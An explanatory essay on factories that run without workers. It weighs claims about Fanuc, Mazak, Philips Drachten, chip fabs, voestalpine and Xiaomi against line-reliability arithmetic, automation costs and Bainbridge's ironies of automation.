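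Six years later, one person at a screen was still supervising the machining of parts at night, according to Fortune's *Japan's Robot King Wins Again* (1987). The whole complex had 1,700 employees. Its roughly 400 robots slightly outnumbered the production workers, who therefore made up a little under a quarter of the staff. The rest worked in research, administration and sales.

Fortune described Fanuc's motor plant as fully automated, although it had 70 workers alongside its 130 robots. It made 18,000 motors a month, up from 10,000 about five years earlier, with a tenth of the workers a conventional plant would have needed. To make this possible, Fanuc had redesigned the motors with far fewer parts. Its engineers also cut the number of parts in a motor controller from 1,070 to 573 and removed all the cables. Robots then assembled a controller in six minutes, compared with 90 before.

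Fanuc dates its first attempt at full automation to 2000, long after Fortune's visit. That year it opened a factory where robots cut, bend, weld and paint sheet metal to make cabinets, according to Fanuc's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS*. The first building handled parts inefficiently and had too many minor stoppages. For a second building, in 2011, Fanuc changed the layout, added buffers between machines and gave the robots built-in cameras. A third, in 2016, checked bends and welds automatically. In 2022 Fanuc began operating the renewed first building, and its stated goal was to run for long hours "with minimal staff" rather than with none.

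### The thirty-day claim

The most repeated claim about Fanuc dates from 2003, when a business magazine reported that robots there were building about 50 robots a day and could run unsupervised for up to 30 days. A Fanuc vice president added that the company turned off the heating and air conditioning as well as the lights.

At 50 robots a day, the plant would make 1,500 in thirty days. If nobody entered during that time, it would need a month's supply of parts at the start and room for 1,500 finished robots at the end. It seems more likely that people delivered parts and took robots away but nobody tended the machines, or that only some of the lines ran unattended for that long.

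In 2021 *Lights-Out Manufacturing*, from the American machine-tool association AMT, repeated both figures, 50 robots a day and 30 days unattended, in the present tense. The first was long out of date. Fanuc's press release that year announcing its 750,000th robot put its capacity at 11,000 a month, or about 370 a day. The 30 days probably came from the same old article as the 50 robots. An undated article in Industrial Automation India, *FANUC production lines can run unattended for weeks*, makes a similar claim but adds that Fanuc keeps people for maintenance and programming.

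Visitors have seen a few people on the floor. BLDGBLOG (2010) quotes a press account in which "you might see four people" on a floor the size of a football field. Anderson (2014) toured a factory for *More Robots = More Jobs*, in a complex with 20 factories and more than 2,700 robots. The visitors turned to stare at the one worker in sight. By 2021 Fanuc was using more than 4,000 robots. The head of its European business said in Controls, Drives & Automation's *Leading by example* (2021) that only a handful of people worked at some of the factories. Most were engineers, who received an alarm on their phones when something went wrong.

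Fanuc now makes a more modest claim than 30 days. In *Introduction of Factories*, the company writes that its machining factories can run unmanned for long hours, including nights and weekends. A weekend from six on Friday evening to eight on Monday morning is 62 hours, less than a tenth of 30 days. Robots do every step of making servo amplifiers, which power the motors, but workers and robots together assemble the heavy parts of Fanuc's moulding and wire-cutting machines.

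The largest of the machining factories opened at Tsukuba in 2018. It has 13 groups of machine tools, each with four to six machines and about as many robots, according to Fanuc's *Tsukuba Machining Factory*. Robots pick raw parts lying in any position out of a bin, and driverless carts take the parts from machining to finishing and inspection. A conveyor carries the finished parts to the robot factory next door. If a camera fails to find a part, the robot tries again instead of stopping the line. Fanuc still finds it hard to automate visual inspection and the inspection of screws.

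Much of this equipment moves parts rather than shaping them. *Direct input and output system*, based on an interview with the engineer Tetsuro Mori, argues that most reports on Fanuc focus on the robots and overlook the material handling that made unmanned operation possible. The sheet-metal factory's early problems, which were largely in handling, support this view.

### Mazak's empty hours

Yamazaki, the machine-tool maker now called Yamazaki Mazak, was selling unmanned factories by 1981. Its own plant at Oguchi had six people on each of two shifts and nobody from midnight to eight in the morning, as Hazelhurst reported in *Japan builds factory with no workers*. Four of the twelve were computer technicians. The company said a conventional factory would need 250 workers per shift, but it was offering unmanned plants to foreign customers for about $20 million, so it had an incentive to choose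 a flattering comparison.

Mazak's plant in Florence, Kentucky, ran without workers at night in 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Employees Exit but Work Goes On*. A machine that could not clear a fault shut down until morning. Mazak claimed the plant was the world's largest automated factory, but it still employed people for intricate jobs.

Mazak later tried for a much longer run at its British plant. *e-Bot Cell proves itself at MAZAK* (2008) describes a lathe with a robot that loads castings weighing up to 140 kilograms. The target was 720 hours of unmanned operation, or 30 days, as in the claim about Fanuc. The cell had been working for more than a year, but the machining manager, Dave Simkin, still treated 720 hours as a goal. He said the figure "runs off the lips quite easily" until one considers everything that has to last that long. The cutting fluid must not run low, the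 machine needs enough spare tools, and someone occasionally has to change the jaws that grip the part.

Mazak also chose the work carefully. It removed flat spots from castings so the robot did not have to turn them to a particular angle, and it added a camera for castings with slots that it could not alter. Shafts with deep holes, where metal shavings might jam, went to a second lathe that an operator loaded by hand. The robot cell made 300 parts a month, or one every 2.4 hours if it ran all 720 hours. Together the two lathes doubled the area's capacity and needed one operator per shift instead of two. The cell was unmanned in the sense that nobody loaded it, but an operator was nearby for sixteen hours a day.

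Okuma's DS3 machine-tool plant in Japan came closer to a long run with nobody there. SEISANZAI Japan's *Next-generation smart factory with 30% increase in MC production capacity* (2019) reports up to 72 hours of unmanned operation at the plant, where machines also supply the cutting oil and collect the shavings. Mazak still makes machine tools in Japan, Kentucky and England, but it does not seem to publish how many hours those plants now run unattended.

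### How the limits of the 1980s have loosened

Fanuc's plant was one of the examples Wright and Bourne had in mind when they listed the precautions that unattended machining required. Manufacturers have relaxed some of these more than others:

| Limit in the late 1980s | Later practice |
|---|---|
| No tolerances finer than 0.002 inches (0.05 mm) | Fanuc's machines detect changes in accuracy, and a machine feeds parts to the measuring station |
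| Staff prove each program over many runs | Mazak selected suitable parts and ran trials before its British cell went into production |
| No awkward shapes, and cautious cutting speeds | Mazak left shafts with deep holes to a lathe with an operator |
| Staff load fixtures and tools by hand | Fanuc's robots pick parts from bins, and machines change the lathe jaws and supply the cutting fluid |

The greatest progress has been in automating preparation that workers did by hand. Simkin named cutting fluid and lathe jaws as obstacles in 2008, and Fanuc had automated the handling of both by the time it opened a new factory for motor parts in June 2024, according to *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory*. The factory opened 16 years after Simkin named these obstacles and more than 40 years after Fanuc first ran unattended at night.

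People still mostly prove the program and decide which parts are safe to run unattended. Ayres describes how a machinist notices trouble from signs such as the colour of the shavings or the smell of hot oil. The machinist can then slow the machine before anything breaks. When no machinist is present, the safest approach is to allow wide margins.

Those margins cost money. Ayres notes that tools from the same batch can differ fourfold in how long they last. If a cutter lasts anywhere from 30 to 120 minutes, and 75 on average, a machinist who replaces each one as it wears out would use about ten in a twelve-hour night. A program that cannot judge wear would have to replace every cutter after 30 minutes and would use 24. The extra expense can still be worthwhile, because the machine would otherwise stand idle all night, but it is one reason a shop that can run unattended may choose not to.

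### The ordinary machine shop

A small shop can run overnight with much less equipment than Fanuc has. A machine works through pallets that people loaded during the day, and it stops if a sensor detects a broken tool. How long it runs depends mainly on how much cutting the workers have prepared. Ten pallets that need 70 minutes each will last almost twelve hours, but if each needs only ten minutes, the machine will finish in less than two.

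Moulds for plastic parts are well suited to unattended machining because a single block of steel can take many hours to carve. Michigan Public reported in 2011 on Midwest Mold Services, a firm of 30 people whose machines kept running in an empty building after the operators had gone home. Each operator programmed several machines, whereas each machine had once needed its own operator. Unattended machining was only part of the firm's business, but its owner, John Hill, said it kept his prices competitive and the 30 jobs secure.

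In the early 2000s, Evans Findings, another small manufacturer, ran its second shift, from 3 p.m. to 10:30 p.m., with no workers present. Its owner hoped to double output within about two years by extending the practice, according to *Working Without Workers*. Pierson, a manager quoted in the same article, saw an advantage in having no one there to restart the machines, because people find ways to keep a faulty process going. He said it is better to find a stopped machine in the morning and work out the cause.

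Overnight machining is still common in 2026, but Singh (2026), in *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?*, finds that the convincing results are in high-volume work with little variety, such as a cell that makes one part for weeks. Shops with short runs rarely recover the cost of the extra sensors, inspection equipment and integration work. Midwest Mold Services seems to be an exception, since a mould shop rarely makes the same thing twice. Variety matters less when one set-up keeps the machine busy all night than when each new part needs a new set-up and little cutting.

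### Philips's shavers at Drachten

Assembly is harder to run unattended than machining, so Philips's shaver factory at Drachten, in the Netherlands, is a more surprising success. *Skilled work, without the worker* (Markoff, 2012) reported that the factory had 128 robot arms doing work that hundreds of people did by hand at a sister plant in China. One arm bent connector wires and slipped them into holes almost too small to see. The arms moved so fast that Philips enclosed them in glass to protect the people supervising them.

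The factory still had several dozen workers on each of three shifts, about a tenth as many as the Chinese plant. The nine workers mentioned in some later accounts were only the quality inspectors at the end of the process.

Philips had 200 robots on its Drachten lines by 2017, according to Omron's *The robots feature both precision and speed* (2017). The site then employed about 1,500 people, including researchers who developed new shavers. It made close to eight million three-headed shavers a year, while the Chinese plant made 20 million simpler ones. These totals come from Industrial Automation India's *A Future-Proof Assembly Concept for High-End Razors*, which is undated but shares text with Omron's article.

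Philips wanted equipment that would still be economical after ten years, but it did not know what its shavers would look like by then. Assembly Magazine describes nine lines of five to eight cells. Each cell works on its own, and separate lines can assemble the shaver's three main components. Philips could therefore hope to change a few cells for a new model and keep the rest. VW could not do this in Hall 54 because its machinery was too rigid.

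The plant was still making shavers in June 2024, when Philips employed 1,700 people at Drachten and planned to cut 400 jobs, according to DutchNews' *Philips to slash Drachten jobs, shift production to Indonesia* (2024). Baby bottles and some other household products were to move to Indonesia and to an outside supplier, while shavers and electric toothbrushes stayed. This suggests that automation had made it competitive to produce shavers in a high-wage country, although having the researchers on the same site may also have helped. Philips does not seem to have published a newer count of workers per shift.

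### Chip factories

Chip factories, or fabs, had already removed most hands-on labour by the 1980s. People shed dust and skin that can ruin a chip, and Ayres wrote in 1988 that manufacturers had to keep them rigorously away from the process. This gave chipmakers a reason to automate that was unrelated to wages.

Most large chip factories built since about 2000 process silicon wafers 300 millimetres across. The wafers travel in sealed boxes of up to 25. A hoist on an overhead rail lowers a box onto a machine, which opens it and processes the wafers using a recipe chosen by the factory's computer. The hoist then takes the box to the next machine. A wafer can go through many hundreds of steps over two or three months without anyone touching it.

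Technicians still work in the clean room day and night to clean, adjust and repair the machines. Bosch's highly automated fab in Dresden opened in 2021 with about 250 employees, and the company expected to need up to 700 to monitor production and maintain the equipment. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC employed about 3,000 people at its Arizona site in 2025, though some of them were preparing further fabs. The site had begun volume production in late 2024. A large fab can process tens of thousands of wafers a month, but companies rarely publish the output of a single fab or the number of people in its clean room at any one time.

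### The wire-rod mill at Donawitz

The Austrian steelmaker voestalpine rolls steel into wire rod at Donawitz, in a mill that has run since 2016. At the official opening, voestalpine (2017) described the €140 million plant as fully automated and put its output at 550,000 tons a year. Bloomberg reported the same year that the mill needed 14 employees, while a 1960s mill of similar capacity had needed as many as 1,000. Most of the time, the only people in the hall were three technicians watching screens high above the line.

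The figures of 14 and three are consistent if the mill runs around the clock. A week has 168 hours and one employee works about 38 of them, so keeping three posts filled takes about 13 people. Fourteen is therefore probably the whole crew across all shifts.

The mill also depends on people outside the crew to make the steel, carry out major repairs and ship the coils. The cranes and the coil warehouse are automatic, but voestalpine also uses forklifts with satellite navigation. The comparison with 1,000 workers may be unfair if the older figure includes jobs like these.

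Rolling is also much simpler to automate than assembly. A steel billet, a long bar, goes through a series of rolls that make it thinner and longer, and comes out as a coil weighing up to three tons. Hot wire is floppy, but the rolls and guides hold it all the way, so no machine has to find it, pick it up or fit it into something else. If the wire comes out of the guides, people have to stop the line and cut the wire away.

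The mill was still in use in December 2025, when the plant builder Danieli announced an upgrade. The upgraded mill will take 180-millimetre square billets instead of 150-millimetre ones and should start up by early 2027, according to SteelOrbis' *Voestalpine subsidiary commissions Danieli for wire rod mill upgrade* (2025). Newer staff figures do not seem to be public.

Donawitz is weak evidence for the forecasts of the 1980s, because most of those forecasts were about plants that make separate items. Refineries and chemical plants had already run with small crews in control rooms for decades.

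### Why these plants succeeded

| | Fanuc and Mazak machining | Mould shop | Drachten | Fab | Donawitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety | Many related parts | Nearly every job differs | One family of shavers | Many chips, one wafer size | Wire from 5 to 60 mm thick |
| Material | Rigid castings and bars | Rigid steel blocks | Small rigid parts, short wires | Rigid wafers | Hot steel, held by rolls |
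| Volume | Medium to high | One or a few | About 8 million a year | Tens of thousands of wafers a month | 550,000 tons a year |
| Product changes | Occasional | Every job | New models on the same lines | Frequent, mostly by recipe | Frequent in thickness, rare in billet size |
| Designer | Plant's owner | Mostly customers | Plant's owner | Owner or customers, within the fab's rules | Plant's owner, to customers' needs |
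| Remaining people | Loading, inspection, repair | Programming, clamping | Supervision, quality checks | Maintenance, engineering | Control room, repair, shipping |

In all of these plants, the handling equipment moves nearly the same object every time, so the products themselves can vary. A pallet has the same base whatever is clamped on top, and a box of wafers looks the same whichever chips are inside. At Donawitz, voestalpine can roll wire in a wide range of thicknesses from one size of billet. Changing the billet size is a much bigger job. For the new size, Danieli will have to modify the furnace, add two rolling stands and upgrade the control software, according to AIST's *Danieli to Upgrade voestalpine Wire Rod Austria’s Mill* (2025). High volume helps to pay for the machinery, but the mould shop runs unattended without it.

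Several of the owners redesigned products or parts that were causing trouble in automated production. Fanuc took the cables out of its motor controllers, and Mazak removed flat spots from its castings. Foxconn had less freedom to change designs because its customers designed the phones. VW, GM and Tesla designed their own cars but still had trouble assembling them by machine. A car has far more parts than a shaver or a motor, many of them flexible, and customers expect more versions of it.

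Cables are a recurring problem even when they are not part of the product. Fanuc had trouble with the wiring of its own robots in its sheet-metal factory and later used wireless devices to avoid cable faults.

The successful owners also took their time. Fanuc has spent more than 20 years improving the sheet-metal factory and more than 40 extending its untended machining, whereas Tesla had allowed itself only months. A company that sells robots can be more patient because its factory helps to sell them. Mazak used its British cell as a demonstrator, and Fanuc's European head said the company automated its plants partly to prove what its products could do. The same degree of automation may not be profitable for other manufacturers.

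Even in these plants, people must handle the exceptions. Yamafuji visited seven plants at seven companies and found that automatic assembly lines still needed people to correct the problem after a stoppage. One of the most frequent causes of stoppages was a part that failed to feed into the machine properly.

### Which targets the plants meet

| Plant, with the date of the evidence | Untended process | Untended shift | Hall without direct labour | Empty site |
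|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanuc machining, 1981 to today | yes | yes | probably not: some inspection is still hard to automate | no |
| Fanuc servo amplifiers, today | yes | unclear | probably | no |
| Mazak at Oguchi, 1981 | yes | yes, eight hours | no | no |
| Okuma DS3, 2019 | yes | yes, up to 72 hours | unclear | no |
| Midwest Mold Services, 2011 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Philips at Drachten, 2012 | yes | no | no: people still check quality | no |
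| Modern fabs, 2020s | yes | no | nearly | no |
| voestalpine at Donawitz, 2017 | yes | nearly: three people above the line | yes, for the rolling line | no |

Running a shift untended does not lead to eliminating direct labour. The mould shop is empty every night, but people handle every block of steel by day. In a fab, hardly anyone touches the product at any hour, but there are always technicians in the clean room because leaving a stopped machine idle until morning is too expensive. A machine shop can let a fault wait because its machines would otherwise be idle overnight.

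## Why the last tasks are the hardest to automate

Even plants that run unattended at night need people to clear jams, test new programs and repair machines. Engineers and psychologists have suggested that long lines stop too often, that the remaining jobs cost too much to automate, and that parts and products vary. They have also suggested that automation leaves people to handle rare faults they have little practice in fixing. A less obvious explanation is that products robots can easily assemble are usually easy for people to assemble too.

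### Reliability in a long line

On an assembly line of 100 stations with no stock of parts between them, one stopped station stops the whole line. Suppose each station is available 99.5 percent of the time, or out of action for about seven minutes a day. If the stations fail independently, the chance that all 100 are working at a given moment is 0.995 to the power of 100, or about 61 percent. The chance rises to about 67 percent if stations cannot fail while the line is stopped.

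For untended work, it matters more how often the line needs a person. Suppose a line has 50 stations and each needs someone once every 500 hours on average, or about once in three weeks of continuous running. Together they need someone every 10 hours. If the stops come at random and independently of each other, the chance of a run without any stop is:

e^(−length of the run ÷ average time between stops)

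The chance of getting through an eight-hour night without an intervention is e^(−0.8), or about 45 percent. For a 90 percent chance, each station would have to average about 3,800 hours, or five months, between interventions. For the same chance of getting through 30 days, each would have to average about 342,000 hours, or 39 years.

With nobody to restart it, the 50-station line runs for an average of 5.5 hours of the eight-hour night. But 50 equally reliable machines that work separately, as in many machine shops, average 7.9 hours each, because a fault stops only one of them. Linking the machines therefore reduces their running time by about 30 percent. This is probably one reason untended machining spread long before untended assembly.

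The invented line is close to a real one. Tsarouhas and Arvanitoyannis (2011), in *Quantitative analysis for peach production line management*, found that an automated peach line ran for an average of about 650 minutes, or nearly 11 hours, between failures and took about 70 minutes to repair. Its failure times followed a bell-shaped distribution, in which about half of the runs last longer than the average, so they did not fit the formula exactly. If a night began just after a repair, the line would run for eight hours without failing more than half the time, while the formula predicts 48 percent.

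According to *Empirical evaluation of exponential and independence assumptions in queueing models* (1999), which presents data from two lines that weld car bodies, researchers often assume that stops are random and independent mainly because this simplifies the mathematics, but the assumptions are often reasonable. They would be wrong if, for example, a bad batch of screws stopped a line four times in an hour. If all stops came in groups of four and the average number of stops stayed the same, 82 percent of nights would pass without a stop instead of 45 percent.

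### Small stops

Many stops are trivial, such as a part that jams in a feeder, and a worker can clear them in seconds. But Lean Manufacturing Online puts minor stops at 20 to 40 percent of all losses on automatic equipment such as assembly machines. Because of these stops, a worker who could in theory look after 15 machines may manage only ten. Running a line unattended over lunch gains little if it stops soon after the operators leave.

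According to the same site, a high-speed machine often completes only 100 to 200 cycles between minor stops before engineers improve it, and more than 10,000 afterwards. At six seconds per cycle, the average time between stops rises from 10–20 minutes to almost 17 hours, so one improved machine could often run overnight without stopping. But a line of 50 machines with no buffers between them would still stop every 20 minutes on average if each machine stopped once in 10,000 cycles.

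Machining has an advantage because its cycles are long. A machine that loads a new pallet every 70 minutes would have to run continuously for more than a year to load 10,000. Its tools still wear with every hour of cutting, but it has far fewer chances to drop or jam a part.

There is good evidence that small stops are a serious obstacle. Chang's *Study on the Mechanisms of Minor-Stoppages* (1997) collected many cases from factories and identified such stops as one of the problems that hinder automatic production. *Micro downtime* (Zennaro, Battini and colleagues, 2018) studied their effect on the bottling lines of the Italian company San Benedetto. Even lines with people nearby can perform poorly. In Lineview's *Global Benchmarking Report* (2025), glass-bottling lines were available 78 percent of the time and had an overall effectiveness of 42 percent, a score that also counts slow running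 and defective products. But planned downtime made up 34 percent of the losses, so small stops explain only some of them.

Companies can greatly reduce minor stoppages, as Hitachi and others did with help from Suehiro, who wrote a book on the subject. Lean Manufacturing Online claims that firms that watch the stops closely and fix their causes usually achieve unattended running eventually. That may be too optimistic, since people who teach such methods have reason to remember the successes, but it is consistent with Fanuc's gradual progress over several decades.

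### What buffers and automatic recovery change

Ayres describes a large flexible manufacturing system (FMS) with buffers, or stocks of part-finished work, between groups of machines. Each buffer stays about half full, so when one group stops, the group before it can keep filling the buffer between them and the group after it can keep drawing from the next one. If several groups do the same work, the computer can also bypass the stopped group and speed up the others, though their tools then wear out faster.

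Buffers are most useful when someone clears the fault quickly. Suppose the 50-station line has a buffer in the middle that holds half an hour's worth of parts and has room for another half hour's worth. By day, a ten-minute stop in one half of the line doesn't affect the other. At night, when nobody clears the fault, the other half runs for 30 more minutes and then stops too. The buffer would have to hold a whole night's work to keep the other half running until morning.

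Automatic recovery helps more. A robot that fails to pick up a part can try again, and a machine with a broken cutter can switch to a spare. The table shows how the 50-station line would perform if the machines cleared some of their own stops:

| Share of stops the machines clear | Average time between interventions | Chance of an untouched 8-hour night | Chance of 30 untouched days |
|---|---|---|---|
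| None | 10 hours | 45% | practically zero |
| 90% | 100 hours | 92% | less than 0.1% |
| 99% | 1,000 hours | 99% | 49% |
| 99.85% | about 6,700 hours | 99.9% | 90% |

Once engineers have eliminated nine-tenths of the stoppages, a factory can practically run unattended overnight, but it is still far from running unattended for a month. The remaining stoppages are probably also harder to fix, because engineers get fewer chances to study a fault that occurs once a year than a jam that occurs every day.

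### The cost of the last job

A job can stay manual even when a machine could do it. Suppose it costs $100,000 to automate an easy job and $1.5 million to automate a hard one, and each saves $70,000 a year in wages. Automating the easy job pays for itself in 1.4 years, and automating the hard one takes 21. Hunt and Hunt reported that companies in the early 1980s wanted their money back within two or three years. The machine for the hard job might well wear out before it had paid for itself.

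The average payback time for a whole project can hide how slowly the hardest job pays back. If a plant has nine easy jobs and one hard one, automating all ten would cost $2.4 million and save $700,000 a year. That would pay back in 3.4 years, which some boards might accept. But the nine easy jobs alone would pay back in 1.4 years, so the plant would do better to leave the tenth to a person.

Running more shifts makes hard jobs more worthwhile to automate. If three people cover a hard job in shifts around the clock, replacing them saves $210,000 a year and the payback time falls to about seven years, which is still too long for many firms.

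Replacing the last person in a hall is worth at most roughly that person's pay plus the cost of keeping the hall lit, heated and safe, even if it lets the whole hall run through the night. The company could get the same night's output by paying someone to do that one job, unless it can't find anyone to work at night.

These prices are invented, but some evidence supports the pattern. According to Ayres, engineering a new use for a robot could cost up to twice as much as the robot. His cost figures for machine tools in a flexible manufacturing system also rise with the tool's flexibility, from about $100,000 for one that repeats a fixed sequence to about $175,000 for one that adapts to what its sensors detect.

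More recently, *Lights-Out Factories* (McKendrick, 2024) quotes Peter Zornio, chief technology officer of the automation company Emerson, as saying, "A completely automated factory won't be worth it financially." He thinks that preparing for every situation would take an enormous number of sensors and a lot of software, and that it is cheaper to keep people who can respond to the unexpected. He also says that no robot can do all the repairs a plant needs, such as balancing a pump or changing the diaphragm in a valve. Emerson would profit from selling the extra equipment, which makes his doubts more credible, but they are still one executive's judgement.

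The cost explanation also fits Philips's decision to use robots at Drachten for work that people did by hand at its sister plant in China, where wages were lower. It is hard to tell how steeply the cost rises, because there is no comparison of real prices for automating the last jobs in many plants. Companies have little reason to publish quotes for machines they decided not to buy.

### Floppy parts, new products and first runs

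A rigid part has a fixed shape, so a robot can locate it with six numbers, three for its position and three for its orientation. A cable can also bend anywhere along its length, and it may bend differently each time the robot touches it. In a lecture on assembly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Kim and Suh (2004) advise designers to avoid flexible components and to minimise delicate and slippery ones. Fanuc did this when it removed the cables from its motor controllers. Car makers cannot easily remove wiring, seat covers and door seals.

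Changes to the product shorten the time a company has to recover the cost of a machine. If a robot cell fits only one model, and that model sells for two years, the company has two years to recover the cost, even if the robot could work for ten. It can reuse the arm, but it may need new grippers, clamps and programs, and it must pay for the engineering again. This was one of Foxconn's difficulties with phones.

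Even rigid metal parts cause trouble early in a new production run. Ayres reports defect rates of 20 percent for parts 6 to 15 of a new run and 10 percent for parts 16 to 25. At those rates, about three of the 20 parts would be bad. If the errors were independent, all 20 would be good only about 4 percent of the time.

Three bad parts hardly matter in a run of 10,000, but they are 12% of a batch of 25, and the batch ends just as production becomes reliable. The defect rates are almost 40 years old, and software that simulates the cutting in advance has probably lowered them since.

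Errors are also more expensive when nobody notices them. Ayres gives the example of a defective watch spring, which costs very little if someone throws it away but much more if someone has to take the watch apart to replace it. If a cutter chips at 9 p.m. and the damage goes undetected, a machine that makes a part every six minutes will have made 100 bad parts by 7 a.m. Untended production therefore needs automatic inspection as well as automatic cutting.

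A plant can make varied parts and still run untended at night. In Jaikumar's comparison, the Japanese systems introduced many more new parts than the American ones, but only Japanese systems ran untended. People can correct a new program by day and let the machine repeat it at night. First-run errors are therefore a good explanation for staffed day shifts but a poor one for the lack of untended night shifts. The evidence on floppy parts comes mainly from case reports, but they agree across cars, phones and shoes.

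### Bainbridge's ironies

Better machines can make the remaining human work harder. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that designers often see operators as unreliable and try to eliminate them, but leave them with whatever tasks the designers can't think how to automate. The result is an arbitrary collection of duties, mostly watching the machines and taking over or calling for help when they go wrong.

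People are bad at watching a process in which very little happens. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not do it effectively for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm can do the job, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Some plants made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

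Taking over from an automated system is difficult partly because manual control skills fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. An expert who has only watched the process may control it like a beginner. He also lacks a feel for its current state. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to see what the process was doing. An operator who takes over in an emergency has no time for that, and he needs more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong.

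Automatic recovery would leave workers on the 50-station line with little practice at fixing faults. Without it, someone has to step in more than twice a day. If the machines clear 99 percent of their stops, someone has to step in about once every six weeks. Four crews sharing the work around the clock would then each handle about two faults a year, and the two might have nothing in common.

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift or practise on a simulator. She also feared that the automated plants of the early 1980s depended on people who had learned their skills by running plants manually, and that later generations would lack those skills. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the most training.

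The problem persists in other industries. A later review, also called *Ironies of Automation* (2017), describes the problem as still unresolved in its subtitle. *D32.4* (2026), a report from Europe's Rail, the European Union's rail research partnership, found that as railway jobs shift towards supervising automated trains, staff face more boredom, fatigue and loss of skill. In a Dutch simulation, automation increased traffic controllers' workload because the information it provided did not match their existing systems and procedures.

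But Bainbridge wrote mainly about continuous processes such as chemical production, with examples from aircraft. She recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. A machine shop can usually stop a machine and leave it until morning, which a pilot can't do with an aircraft. In most factories, technicians who were out of practice would therefore take longer to make repairs, but the delay wouldn't create an emergency. VW's need for 85 specially trained fault-finders in Hall 54 supports the idea that automation can demand more skill. It is also plausible that factory technicians get worse as faults become rarer, but there is much less direct evidence for this.

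### When a better design removes the need for robots

Design for assembly is a method of reducing the number of parts in a product and making the rest easier to put together. The designer asks three questions about each part:

- Does it move relative to the parts already in place?
- Does it have to be made of a different material?
- Does it have to be separate so that other parts can go in or come out?

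If the answer to all three is no, the designer can try to combine it with another part.

Boothroyd (1987), in *Design for assembly*, tested the method on a small product with a spindle and three sheet-metal pieces. Its 20 screws, nuts and washers brought the total to 24 parts. The best redesign had only two, a spindle that snapped into a single piece of metal. These are the estimated assembly costs per unit:

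| | 24 parts | 2 parts |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 98 cents | about 8 cents |
| By robot, at 200,000 units a year | about 38 cents | about 4 cents |

Robots would save 60 cents per unit on the original design, but redesigning the product and still assembling it by hand would save 90 cents. After the redesign, robots would save only four cents more. At 200,000 units a year, the annual savings from robots would fall from $120,000 to $8,000.

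In a second example, Boothroyd replaced a base made from several machined pieces and 36 fasteners with one casting. This cut the estimated cost from $128.33 to $51.87 and left no assembly work to automate.

Many design changes that make a product easier for robots to assemble also help people, such as using fewer parts and inserting them from fewer directions. *Design for Assembly in Action* (1987) describes one set of procedures for manual assembly, high-speed machines and robots, and applies it to two printers, the IBM Proprinter and the Epson MX80. A company can therefore redesign a product for robots and then find that it no longer needs them. It will have cut most of its assembly labour without getting any closer to a factory that runs without workers.

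Boothroyd's figures are estimates for two products, and he co-wrote the handbook that taught the method. They show that the effect can be large, but not how common it is. Fanuc still used robots after redesigning its motors, as did Philips after redesigning its shavers. High volume can justify small savings. At Drachten's output of about eight million shavers a year, saving just four cents on each would save $320,000 a year. Design for assembly therefore weakens the case for robots mainly for products with modest sales.

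### Why forecasters missed this

A forecaster who watches one machine run overnight can easily overestimate how reliably a whole factory would run unattended. One station from the 50-station line has a 98 percent chance of running through an eight-hour night without help, but the whole line has only a 45 percent chance.

Trade magazines probably encouraged the mistake. Wright and Bourne, whom Ayres quotes, complained that these magazines showed each machine as a "black box" with its own controller, which could lead senior managers to think it already worked unattended. They listed 14 functions that an intelligent machine tool would need and estimated the computing each would take. Controlling the machine tool itself accounted for only 12.5 percent of the total. The rest was for work such as planning, inspection, gripping parts and watching the process through a camera, much of which machinists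 were still doing.

Linking machines also added software costs. According to Ayres, software made up about a third of the cost of a stand-alone numerically controlled machine and 37 to 48 percent of the cost of a flexible manufacturing system. Its share reportedly reached half in one showcase factory in Japan. The extra software had to schedule the work, connect the machines and handle their faults, and engineers had to write much of it separately for each plant.

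Some of the people who predicted early dates gained from them. A company that sells robots or unmanned factories wants customers to believe that their competitors will soon have them. A manager who wants money for an automated plant has to promise quick results, and may have changed jobs by the time the results are clear.

A board can choose an overly optimistic plan even if nobody exaggerates. Suppose a plant will really cost $20 million, and five teams honestly estimate $14 million, $17 million, $20 million, $23 million and $26 million. The estimates are right on average, but a board that picks the cheapest plan will underestimate the cost by $6 million. The same can happen with opening dates.

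Such incentives did exist, and they may explain why companies publicised early dates. But they don't explain why the robot users in the 1982 Society of Manufacturing Engineers survey were as far off as Engelberger, who sold robots. The users more likely extrapolated from early successes, expecting the rapid growth of the first easy applications to continue.

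## Dark-factory announcements since 2020

Since 2020, many of the best-known claims about factories without workers have come from China, in phone assembly and ore processing as well as machining. Companies seldom say how much of a site the claim covers, who is still on shift, or how much the plant actually produces. Most of the published figures come from the companies themselves.

### Xiaomi's phone plant at Changping

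The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi built a small phone plant at Yizhuang, in Beijing, in 2019. It then planned a much larger one, which China Daily described in October 2020 as "completely-unmanned" (*Xiaomi plans new intelligent factory to make 10m smartphones annually*). The new plant, in Beijing's Changping district, began mass production in July 2024, according to *Xiaomi Starts Mass Producing Phones at New USD330 Million Smart Factory* (Shi, 2024).

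When Xiaomi's factory opened, the company's founder and chief executive, Lei Jun, said that "100% of the key processes are automated", according to the technology magazine New Atlas. *One Smartphone Every Six Seconds* (Chiang, 2025) gives a rate of 81 percent for the whole factory, citing a Xiaomi marketing director. If that is the share of production steps that are automated, and a phone takes about 200 steps, people still do almost 40 of them.

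Visitors have described some of these steps. Workers load components into the machines that place them on circuit boards, and they move assembled phones to the packaging equipment, according to Huy Duc (2026), in *Inside Xiaomi’s near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds*. People also clean camera lenses under a microscope, and technicians step in when the system sounds an alarm. Schmidt, in *Factory visit at Xiaomi*, reported this in February 2026 and gave Xiaomi's comparison with a conventional phone factory:

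| | Conventional line | Xiaomi's line |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 600 metres | 310 metres |
| Employees | about 450 | 220 |
| Phones per hour | 300 | 600 |
| Hours of work per phone, if all employees work at once | 1.5 | 0.37 |

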